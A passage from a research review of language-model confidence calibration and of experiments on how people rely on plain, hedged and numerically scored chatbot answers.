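|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, clean | 89% | 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Fable 5, buried | 81% | 0.10 | 0.017 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, clean | 83% | 0.16 | 0.024 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, buried | 79% | 0.19 | 0.044 | 0.016 |

(The estimates use four broad bands of confidence, so they miss differences within a band. Fable 5's buried figures leave out four answers with no stated confidence.)

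Anthropic's Fable 5 passes in both conditions, though narrowly in the first, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol fails in both. In the clean condition, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in each of its 123 answers and averaged 98.5%, but 83% were right. A user would have been better off knowing only that overall accuracy than seeing the model's confidence in each answer.

Fable 5's result with buried evidence is fragile because nearly two thirds of its resolution comes from six answers that it marked below 60%, only one of which was right. Without those six, the calibration term would be 0.014 and the resolution 0.011, and the cue would fail. Flagging a few very doubtful answers is still useful to almost anyone, but six answers are too few to show how often it would happen.

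Sánchez's automatic grader also marked some right answers wrong because of their format, for example "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", which makes models look more overconfident than they are. A more lenient matching rule changed 46 marks across the twelve combinations of model and condition, or about four in each. Four more right answers would raise GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy in the clean condition to 86%, still 12 points below its stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions also had right answers marked wrong, and correcting the answer key raised accuracy by three to five points.

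OpenAI's GPT-6 models were overconfident too. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had six models judge 9,852 items for hallucinations such as invented facts or contradictions. The ECE was 0.157 for gpt-6-sol and 0.187 for gpt-6-luna. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the first is for verbalized confidence, while gpt-6-luna chooses between fixed verdicts and returns a probability for each.

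gpt-6-sol was at least 90% confident in 88% of its judgments, and it made 69% of its errors at that level. It was wrong on roughly one judgment in five. On those figures, its error rate was about 16% when it was at least 90% confident and about 52% when it was less confident. So a reading below 90% was a useful warning. As a number to take at face value, though, the confidence probably did net harm. Dividing the judgments into these two groups gives a resolution of about 0.014, and an ECE of 0.157 means a calibration term of at least 0.025. A finer grouping would raise the resolution somewhat, so this is only a rough estimate.

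The other four models in the test, which all choose between fixed verdicts, had lower ECEs, between 0.083 and 0.136. One was jev, whose maker trains it with a method meant to produce calibrated decisions, according to *Narrow Decision Models*. Its confidence was still somewhat too high on average. Among the five models that return probabilities, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and the choice of model only 15%. A model's calibration on one task is therefore a poor guide to its calibration on another.

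### Whether models act on their stated confidence

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models hold back answers when their stated confidence is low and a mistake carries a large penalty. They told each model that a right answer earned one point, "ABSTAIN" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, up to 100. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least 10 ÷ 11, or 91%, so a model that states 50% confidence should abstain.

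The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51%. At penalties of 10 or more, its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence only 19% of the time. Instructing it to use its confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

The stated confidence did not change with the penalty either. This is good for users, because stated confidence should reflect how likely the answer is to be right, regardless of the stakes.

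Wang, Zhou and colleagues then applied the abstention rule themselves, using the models' stated confidence. The worst possible average score was −1, and abstaining every time scored 0. At the higher penalties, GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to almost zero. Gemini 3 Flash rose only from −0.52 to −0.17, because its average stated confidence was 89% and its ECE was 50%. Filtering by stated confidence helped both models, but abstaining every time would have scored higher.

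If someone used a model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer, the Brier score, where lower is better, would be at most 0.25, whatever that accuracy was. It would reach 0.25 only if the model were right half the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, all ten models scored between 0.33 and 0.79, so their stated confidence was a worse guide than their overall accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that most of the models answered much more accurately, only two scored worse than 0.25. Gemini 3 Flash's average confidence there was 94%, just five points higher than on Humanity's Last Exam, but its ECE was 6% instead of 50%.

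## Why a chatbot's silence about confidence is not neutral

Pilots who flew the icing approaches without the aid got no advice and had to work out what was wrong from the aircraft's behaviour. A chatbot user who sees no confidence cue still gets an answer, usually in fluent, assured prose. People mostly take such an answer as a sign that the chatbot is sure, so the no-cue baseline is not neutral.

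### How people read a plain answer

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this with a trivia game in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They asked 25 people for the capitals of little-known countries and showed them the opening words of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's...". Players never saw the city Marvin suggested, so they had little except the wording to go on when choosing whether to rely on the answer or look it up later.

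Players relied on strongly worded answers 89.4% of the time and on plain ones ("The answer is...") 86.3% of the time. For hedged answers the figure was 9.5%. Marvin's silence about confidence therefore had almost the same effect as a claim to be certain. The rates for single phrases show how far down the scale a plain answer would have to move before people treated it as doubtful:

| Opening words | Players who relied on the answer |
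|---|---|
| "I am confident it's" | 100% |
| Plain answers (average) | 86% |
| "Undoubtedly it's" | 84% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "It is possible it's" | 20% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |

(With 25 players, one person moves the figure for a phrase by four points, so small differences mean little.)

Chatbots also mostly give plain answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions in 2023 without requesting confidence, only about 5% of the answers included any expression of it. Training may have encouraged this, since an open-source reward model gave plain answers a higher average score (4.03) than strongly worded ones (0.82) or hedged ones (−1.86).

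Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, ran a similar game with people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each pair of languages. Each person answered 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. They relied on strongly worded answers 65% of the time on average, well below the 89% in the earlier game.

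Rathi and colleagues write that people rely on plain answers more than on strongly worded ones. In the earlier game, reliance on plain answers was three points lower, but with only 25 players that gap is too small to show which kind people rely on more. The order hardly matters for the comparison with a confidence cue, because people in both studies treated the two kinds of answer much alike. People relied on plain answers somewhat less in French and German than in English.

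### How often people would follow a wrong answer

High reliance does no harm if the answers are right. To find out how often strongly worded answers are wrong, Rathi and colleagues gave three models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language and prompted them to add a phrase expressing their confidence. They multiplied the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong by the rate at which people relied on such answers to get what they call "overreliance risk", the chance that someone relies on a strongly worded answer that is wrong.

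| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's reliance on strongly worded answers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Share of those answers wrong, GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| Share of those answers wrong, Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

The product assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. This had to be true in the game because players couldn't see the answers, but real users would catch some of the mistakes. The two factors in the product also come from different questions, since people played with geography trivia and the models answered exam questions from many subjects.

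The same method gives a rough figure for answers with no confidence phrase. GPT-4o got 19% of the English exam questions wrong. If people rely on its plain answers as often as on its strongly worded ones, they will follow a wrong answer about 13% of the time (66% × 19%), compared with 7.5% for strongly worded answers. GPT-4o was overconfident when it wrote "I am confident", and one in nine of those answers was wrong. But they were still right more often than the rest, and a plain style hides that difference. Someone who saw no confidence phrases would therefore follow more wrong answers, and more right ones, than someone who saw the overconfident phrases.

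### What people think a model knows

These games hid the answers, so wording mattered more than it would in an ordinary chat. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* describes experiments in which people read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities and did not show to anyone.

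In the first experiment, 122 people each judged 40 questions with the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 people saw explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The last column below covers only judgments from the second experiment where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Ranking is again the share of right–wrong pairs in the correct order, where guessing gives 50%.

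| | Model's internal confidence | People, default explanations | People, matching explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini, ECE | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5, ranking | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| PaLM 2, ranking | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini, ranking | 78% | 59% | 69% |

With default explanations, people could hardly tell the models' right answers from the wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated them fairly well. When GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, people's calibration error was mainly overconfidence.

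Some of that overconfidence comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted an even spread of the model's internal confidence, so they included far more doubtful answers than a normal sample would have. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a large set of trivia questions but on only 63% of the ones participants saw, and nobody had told them that these were unusually hard for the model. The participants' poor ranking of the answers is more worrying, since a better sense of the model's overall accuracy would not have fixed it.

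The second experiment also varied the length of the explanation. The longest versions had about 64 to 115 words, the short ones had 24 to 34, and the shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (their confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones 54% of the time with the long versions and 57% with the shortest). Length is therefore a confidence cue with no resolution, and a chatbot can't avoid giving it because every answer has some length.

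Other features of a reply have a similar but smaller effect. *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the Marvin game, found that a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by an average of 1.7 points. People also relied more on answers about mathematics than on answers about law (90% against 83% for strongly worded answers, and 15% against 7% for hedged ones), perhaps because they think of an AI as a kind of calculator.

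The matching explanations in the table narrowed both gaps. The improvement is somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the cut-offs for "sure" and "somewhat sure" to suit the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's ECE was 0.20 and their ranking was 65%, still better than with the default explanations.

Better judgment of the answers didn't lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, people gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning was little use to them because they had no way to find a better answer. It would be more useful to someone who can look things up.

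### Plain answers, hedged answers and no AI

The experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, comes closest to repeating the 2001 icing comparison with a language model, because it includes both a no-advice and a no-cue baseline. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople can't answer, and let everyone search the web. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, with links to sources, and four of the eight answers were wrong.

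One of the three AI groups saw only plain answers. In the other two, half the answers opened with a hedge, in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") for one group and in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like...") for the other. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Did their own web search |
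|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% | 93% |
| Plain answers | 81% | 64% | 19% |
| Some impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 23% |
| Some first-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 27% |

(The 58% is how often people without AI reached the same answer on their own.)

People given plain answers did ten points worse than people with no AI, perhaps because they searched the web less. Almost everyone without AI searched, but fewer than one in five did once they had an answer. The pilots without an aid had no substitute like web search, whereas chatbot users often have a decent source that the advice makes them less likely to consult.

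As in the icing experiment, wrong advice cost more than right advice gained. When the AI was right, plain answers raised accuracy from 78% to 89%. When it was wrong, they lowered it from 65% to 33%. On these figures the AI would have to be right about 75% of the time to break even with no AI:

p = 31.7 ÷ (31.7 + 10.6) ≈ 75%

That is within the icing aid's range of 73% to 83%, though the agreement is partly luck. There were few questions, and people might trust a more accurate AI more and search even less.

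First-person hedges raised accuracy by nine points over plain answers. The gain from impersonal hedges was smaller and could be due to chance. The hedges were placed at random, so they gave no indication of which answers were right. They still helped because the AI was right only half the time and people given plain answers trusted it far more than that, so anything that made them more suspicious would have raised accuracy.

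Random hedging would stop helping once the AI became accurate enough. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right (from 92% to 89%) and raised it by 8 points when the AI was wrong (from 44% to 52%). Adding such hedges at random would therefore improve overall accuracy only until the AI was right about 74% of the time. Impersonal hedges lowered accuracy by 12 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15 when it was wrong, so they would stop helping at about 57%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that blanket hedging would do more harm than good for a model that is usually right.

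### How much harm an overconfident cue can add

If people already treat a plain answer as close to certain, an overconfident cue can't raise their reliance much further, but a hedge can lower it a lot. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 20 are wrong. At the rates from the first Marvin game, people would follow 17 of the wrong answers if all 100 were plain, and 18 if all were strongly worded. If all were hedged, they would follow only two of the wrong answers, but also only eight of the 80 right ones, compared with 69 when the answers were plain.

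An inflated confidence number can be better than none. Without one, the user with a 90% threshold in the earlier example would have trusted every answer.

Real people aren't quite as trusting as that user. When Kim and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in the AI's plain answers, the average was 3.95 out of 5. When a plain answer was wrong, a third of people's final answers were still right. The bilingual players relied on only about two thirds of strongly worded answers. The less certain an answer without a cue seems to people, the more an inflated cue can increase their reliance on it. The 86% from the first Marvin game therefore probably makes overconfidence look less harmful than it is.

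Whether a miscalibrated cue is worse than no cue also depends on how often the chatbot is right. If it is right 97% of the time, people who treat its plain answers as near-certain are about right, so silence does less harm and an overconfident cue has less room to improve on it. On hard questions, where the same chatbot might be right 60% of the time, people who treat its plain answers as near-certain are far too confident.

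### When people discount a hedge

A cue can only improve on silence if people take its warnings seriously, and they don't always. In the medical experiment, when the AI hedged and its answer was wrong, about half of people's final answers were right, compared with 65% for people who had no AI. Most people thought the hedges meant that the AI couldn't answer the question or that the question was hard. A few thought the AI was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human, which gave them little reason to check its answer.

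The near-total effect of hedges in the Marvin game, where reliance fell to 9.5%, therefore doesn't extend to a chatbot that shows its answer. In the medical experiment, a first-person hedge lowered agreement with the answer by 6 points, and an impersonal hedge lowered it by 14.

Language matters too. Of the answers in which GPT-4o expressed its confidence in Japanese, 59% were hedged, in keeping with ordinary Japanese usage. One might expect this to protect Japanese speakers, but Rathi and colleagues found that the same bilingual people relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. If everyone says "I think" as a matter of course, it isn't much of a warning. (GPT-4o's overreliance risk was also about 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English, but more of that difference came from its extra errors than from people's extra reliance.)

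People also judge a phrase against how the speaker usually talks. In *Rel-A.I.*, 50 people played with two agents that answered the same 30 questions. One agent mixed moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure" with strong ones, and the other mixed them with hedges. People relied on the moderate phrases 52% of the time when the confident agent used them and 57% when the hesitant agent did.

The same could be true of silence. If a chatbot hedges whenever it is unsure, its plain answers should deserve more trust, and Zhou and colleagues recommend that models use plain statements only when they are confident. But poorly placed hedges could lead people to trust the remaining plain answers too much. There was little sign of this in the medical experiment. People agreed with 81% of plain answers when no answers were hedged, 85% when some of the other answers had impersonal hedges, and 80% when some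 had first-person hedges. However, eight questions may be too few for people to learn when a chatbot hedges.

Hedging has a downside for the developer too. Only 40% of players wanted another round with the hesitant agent, compared with 74% for the confident one. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the AI again, although impersonal hedges did not. A company that wants people to come back therefore has a reason to leave expressions of uncertainty out of its chatbot's answers.

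Strongly worded wrong answers can worsen people's later decisions. Zhou and colleagues ran longer, 50-round versions of the Marvin game with visible answers and feedback after each decision. When Marvin worded its right answers strongly and hedged its wrong ones, players made the best choice 97% of the time, and after about 20 rounds they relied on only 1% of the hedged answers. In another version, Marvin gave five strongly worded wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Players made the best choice in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the later ones, even though Marvin's wording was accurate by then. They also relied on 9% of the hedged answers, all of which were wrong.

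Underconfidence did less lasting harm. When Marvin hedged five right answers in the early rounds, players did worse at first (66%) but recovered to 98%. A comparison of single answers would miss the slower recovery from overconfidence, so the one extra wrong answer in the example of 100 probably understates the harm of an overconfident cue. It is unclear by how much, because no group in the longer games saw wrong answers in plain wording. If players had read plain wording as confident too, wrong answers without a confidence cue might have reduced their trust in Marvin just as much.

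## What happens when a confidence cue is added to advice

If people treat an answer without a confidence cue as nearly certain, adding an accurate cue should help by showing them which answers to doubt. In most experiments that compared advice with and without a cue, people responded to the cue, but their decisions did not become more accurate.

### Guessing incomes with a calibrated cue

In an early experiment of this kind, reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants had eight facts about the person, such as age, occupation and years of education, and a machine-learning model to help them. After 20 practice cases, each participant worked through 40 more. They made their own prediction, saw any information the model provided, and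 then chose whether to submit their prediction or the model's. Half of them also saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

The cue was well calibrated. Zhang and colleagues drew equal numbers of cases from each ten-point band of confidence between 50% and 100%, so the model's average confidence was about 75%, and it was right 75% of the time. The participants were right 65% of the time on their own.

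In a study by Zhang and colleagues, people who saw no confidence cue switched to the model's prediction about equally often whatever its confidence. People who saw the cue switched more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch less often when it was below 60%. Researchers call this trust calibration, because people rely more on the advice that is more likely to be right. Yet the cue made no significant difference to how many final predictions were right. Zhang and colleagues break down switching by the model's confidence, not by whether its advice was right.

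Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. When the model's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with its prediction already, so extra trust changed few decisions. When it was low, they had good reason to doubt the prediction but no better answer of their own. Participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence.

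In a yes-or-no task, a prediction that is only 55% likely to be right is still a better choice than its opposite, unless the user has information the model lacks. The cue had some resolution (about 0.02, estimated from the five bands), but the typical participant would have done best by accepting every prediction, with or without it.

The people without a cue also knew more than most chatbot users do. They learned the model's accuracy on the last ten practice cases, and after each later case they found out whether it had been right, so they are closer to the overall-reliability baseline than to people who know nothing about the aid.

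Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, used the same task with 94 people, 50 of whom saw the model's confidence. They picked 20 cases to make the cue accurate. The model averaged 60% confidence on ten cases and got six right, and it averaged 90% confidence on the other ten and got nine right.

Again, the cue made no significant difference to accuracy. People who saw it accepted less of the wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the right advice. Since three quarters of the advice was right, acceptance of wrong advice had to fall by three percentage points to make up for each one-point fall in acceptance of right advice.

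The cue made Ma and colleagues' participants rely on the model less, whereas Zhang and colleagues' participants relied on it more. Feedback may explain the difference. Ma and colleagues showed people the true answer for only two training examples, so those without a cue had little chance to learn that the model was wrong a quarter of the time. If they assumed it was nearly always right, any accurate confidence score would have lowered their trust. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 study of breast-cancer diagnosis, is consistent with this explanation. In it, a low confidence score reduced people's trust in the AI compared with no score, while a high score made no significant difference.

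A person also has to weigh the model's confidence against their own, which may be badly off. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, people with poorly calibrated self-confidence tended to accept more wrong advice and reject more correct advice. In a later experiment, everyone saw the model's confidence, and some people first had help calibrating their own. Those who had help rejected less correct advice and made more accurate decisions, but they accepted just as much wrong advice.

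Even when the model and the user are both well calibrated, combining their judgments doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites a proof that any fixed rule for combining calibrated confidence from two or more predictors can do worse than the worst of them, apart from trivial rules such as always following the same predictor. It also cites work showing that a cue can be calibrated for the model but not for the user. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence on each of 100 cases and gets 70 right. The user has noticed something odd about 50 of them, and the model is right on 25 of those and on 45 of the rest. The 70% is correct overall, but it is 20 points too high for the odd cases and 20 points too low for the others.

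### Adding a language model's own number

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, tested the effect of showing people the confidence that language models actually state. The 1,161 people analysed each answered ten yes-or-no questions and said how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers generated the questions from linked facts so that models would have to reason, not just recall an answer. Everyone could then revise. One group got no help, another saw the answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and a third also saw the model's stated probability that its answer was correct.

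The three models were right on 62% to 81% of the questions, and their average stated confidence was between 85% and 96%. On average they were about 21 points overconfident.

| Group | People | Right before revising | Right after revising | Own confidence after revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 396 | 64.8% | 65.2% | 69.2% |
| Model's answer | 386 | 63.0% | 69.0% | 77.7% |
| Model's answer and its confidence | 379 | 62.4% | 69.9% | 84.5% |

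Compared with no advice, the answer alone raised accuracy by 5.6 points and the answer with a confidence cue raised it by 7. The difference was not significant. But the cue made people significantly more overconfident. After adjusting for each group's starting point, overconfidence rose by 4.2 points with the answer alone and by 7.6 with the answer and cue.

This cue fails the break-even condition for all three models. On Sun and colleagues' larger set of 10,000 questions, the estimated calibration term is about 0.05 or more and the estimated resolution is about 0.02 or less. Yet people who saw the cue were no less accurate than those who saw the answer alone. Both groups were about as accurate as they would have been if they had accepted every answer, which would have scored about 70%. People who saw only the answers already relied on them so heavily that adding an inflated confidence number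 could lower accuracy little further.

The confidence cue did harm by making people more overconfident. People who saw only the model's answer were 78% sure on average, and those who also saw its confidence were 85% sure, although about 70% of the answers were right in both groups. Someone who checks any answer they are less than 80% sure of would check at the first group's average confidence but not at the second's. Sun and colleagues make a similar point with a model of people who invest more time or money the surer they are. Overconfidence makes them invest too much, and the loss can outweigh the benefit of being right more often.

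Zhang and colleagues had expected showing confidence to help more when people and the model struggle with different cases. That seems to have been so here, since the correlation between people's confidence and the models' confidence was only 0.08. Confidence may not have helped more partly because the numbers hardly ever looked like warnings. Sun and colleagues' straight-line fit for GPT-4o puts accuracy at about 80% for answers marked 100%, but only about 54% for answers marked 90%, which is lower than most people would expect.

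The results by level of confidence support this. When a model was more than 90% confident, its answer raised people's accuracy by about 10 points without the cue and about 12 with it. When it was less confident, accuracy fell by about 3 points with or without the cue, though a fall that small could be chance. Sun and colleagues do not give separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

### Uncertainty for words, steps and whole answers

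Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, do give those rates. They asked 192 people eight hard medical questions and showed them answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. People could follow links in the answer or search the web. A quarter of them saw no uncertainty. The others saw one of three displays:

- token level, with each word shaded red according to how improbable the model had found it
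- relation level, a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each
- whole-answer level, a single bar showing the uncertainty that the model itself reported.

The researchers wanted the displays to resemble what current systems might show, so they did not select answers based on the quality of the confidence numbers. They warn that such numbers are often too high.

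| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Token level | 89% | 57% | 65% |
| Relation level | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Whole-answer level | 77% | 55% | 62% |

(These are estimates from a statistical model, and another table in the paper has figures that differ by up to about five points.)

None of the displays changed accuracy significantly. Shading words made people agree with the AI significantly more often, but the increase was about six points for both right and wrong answers, so the benefit and the harm cancelled out. With the whole-answer display, people accepted fewer right answers and more wrong ones, as would be expected from a harmful cue. But these differences and the four-point drop in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

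Villavicencio and colleagues' participants were also fairly sceptical to begin with. They agreed with 67% of the answers that came without an uncertainty cue, compared with 81% in Kim and colleagues' similar experiment. Most were graduates, many of whom said they already knew that chatbots make things up, so a cue had less to add.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared a poor cue and a good one with no cue, as thirty programmers corrected AI-written code. The poor cue highlighted the words the AI had given the lowest probability. The good one highlighted the parts that programmers would probably need to change, based on other programmers' earlier corrections of the same code.

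Programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits with the good cue than with no highlighting. The poor cue brought no benefit on a range of measures, but the experiment did not find that it was harmful. A model may give a function's name a low probability because many names would do, and give a high probability to a "1" that should be "−1", so the programmer looks in the wrong place. The highlights showed where an error might be, not how likely the whole answer was to be right.

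### Labels that carry no information

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, ran a much larger experiment, with 5,151 American adults, but measured opinions instead of decisions. Each person saw one conversation with a chatbot about caring for a plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with one of these:

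- no indicator
- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

The researchers paired both high and low confidence with right and wrong answers, so the confidence cues had no resolution. If half the answers at each level were right, the high percentage was 35 points too high and the low one 20 points too low, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 28 points.

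People rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, and those marked as low confidence 3.62. Right answers also scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so a cue unrelated to correctness affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Both effects were small, however, and people did not find the chatbot significantly more or less accurate or trustworthy with any indicator than with none.

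After people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer significantly affected their trust. The level of confidence shown still did, and trust fell further when a wrong answer had been marked high-confidence. Each person saw only one conversation, so nobody could learn that the marks were meaningless or start to ignore them.

### The missing three-way comparison

The most direct test would give the same advice to three groups, one with no cue, one with a calibrated cue and one with a miscalibrated cue. No known experiment does this. Existing studies compare two of the three conditions. Some lack a no-cue baseline, including the city-photo experiment by Li and colleagues and an experiment in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022).

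| Experiment | No cue | Calibrated cue | Miscalibrated cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – |
| Ma and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | – | Yes |
| Warren and colleagues (ratings only) | Yes | – | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | – | Yes | Yes |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | – | Yes | Yes |

Price's drug-plan experiment came closest to comparing the two displays with the same advice, but the aid was more accurate in the block with the false display.

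Combining separate studies doesn't establish whether an inflated confidence cue is better than none. Zhang and colleagues found that a calibrated cue was about as good as no cue, and Vodrahalli and colleagues found that an inflated cue led to better answers than a roughly calibrated one. But in Vodrahalli and colleagues' study, the advice came from the pooled guesses of earlier participants and was right 80% of the time, and participants got no feedback on individual questions. Under those conditions, the calibrated cue may have been better or worse than no cue.

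Sun and colleagues' result is also harder to interpret because the study had no fourth group that saw corrected numbers, with GPT-4o's "90%" shown as 54%. The cue made people more overconfident, but perhaps any number beside an answer makes it seem more authoritative. If people who saw corrected numbers had been less overconfident than people who saw no number, the harm would have come from the miscalibration and not from showing a number.

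These studies also have small samples. If every judgment is treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 2 percentage points for Sun and colleagues, 3 for Zhang and colleagues, 4 for Ma and colleagues and 7 for Villavicencio and colleagues. The true margins are wider because the judgments are not all independent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference when people are right about 70% of the time, an experiment would need about 8,000 judgments per group, roughly twice as many as Sun and colleagues collected. A finding of "no significant effect" in these studies therefore does not rule out a small benefit or harm from the cue.

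### What the display changes when the number may be wrong

A confidence label can be right even when the number behind it is slightly wrong. If a chatbot marks an answer "high confidence" whenever its number is above 75%, an answer that it rates at 95% but that is really 80% likely to be right still gets the correct label. But the developer's cut-off replaces the user's, so someone who needs 90% can't tell an 80% answer from a 99% one. Labels also don't help when nearly all of a model's numbers are high. Most of the answers in Sun and colleagues' experiment would have been labelled "high confidence", which would have hidden the useful difference between 90% and 100%.

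Percentages keep that difference, but people may not use it. Most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. But in the experiment, before people knew whether the answer was right, trust was lowest with percentages and highest with labels. The difference in rated accuracy between high-confidence and low-confidence answers did not depend significantly on the format, so there was no sign that an exact but wrong number misled people more than a wrong label did.

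It may matter whether the display shows confidence or uncertainty. Sun and colleagues' participants read the probability that an answer was correct and became surer of their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues' whole-answer bar showed uncertainty in red, and people were slightly less sure of their answers with it (4.09 out of 5) than with no display (4.25). The questions, models and participants all differed, so the framing may not be the cause. But "10% uncertain" draws attention to the doubt that "90% sure" plays down, and making people more doubtful would be helpful if the model is overconfident.

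More detail can make a wrong number more dangerous by discouraging people from checking it. When people saw the diagram of arguments, they followed a link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% when they saw no uncertainty. People who saw the single bar reported using the links more often than people who saw the diagram. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside checking. But its arguments and percentages came from the same model as the answer, so the same error could affect all of them.

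Sources give people something to check that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people who saw both sources and a sentence about confidence gave the highest ratings for having enough information to judge the answer. But sources only help if people open them. Several interviewees had come across links to pages that didn't exist, and one admitted they probably wouldn't check a source when in a hurry.

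The interviewees also disagreed about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked. Someone who reads "85% confident" that way may skip a check they need, even if the 85% is perfectly calibrated.

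## What people do when the confidence score is wrong

In the city-photo study, Li and colleagues isolated the effect of a wrong confidence score by changing the score while keeping the quality of the advice the same. They ran two experiments with 126 people in each. Participants answered before and after seeing the AI's suggestion, which was right 70% of the time for everyone.

### A score ten points too high or too low

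In the first experiment, the AI's confidence averaged 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Individual scores were within 15 points of the average. Each person practised on ten photos, answered a survey and then went on to 30 more. Nobody learned whether any answer was right.

All three groups improved on their own first answers. The gain was 11.9 points when average confidence matched accuracy, 7.2 points when it was too high and 6.5 when it was too low. An error of ten points in average confidence therefore reduced the benefit of the advice by around 40% to 45%.

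The rates at which people switched to the AI's answer explain what happened to the benefit. The table shows how many right answers an average person gained and lost by changing their mind over the 30 photos. These figures are this report's own calculations, based on the switching rates and the change in accuracy.

| AI's average confidence | Right answers gained | Right answers lost | Change in accuracy |
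|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 3.5 | 1.5 | +6.5 points |
| 70% (matched) | 5.7 | 2.1 | +11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 5.6 | 3.5 | +7.2 points |

The inflated score made people defer more often than the matched score did, which led them to abandon more right answers without correcting more wrong ones. One likely reason is that people who saw the matched score already accepted about three quarters of the right suggestions that contradicted them, so most of the advice they still rejected was wrong. People who saw the low score abandoned slightly fewer right answers but missed many more chances to correct wrong ones.

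"Matched" here means only that the AI's average confidence equals its accuracy, which is how Li and colleagues define good calibration. A cue can meet that standard even if every score is wrong, like the cue that put 85% on the easy questions and 75% on the hard ones. The measured harm from a wrong score might have been larger if the comparison group had seen a fully calibrated one.

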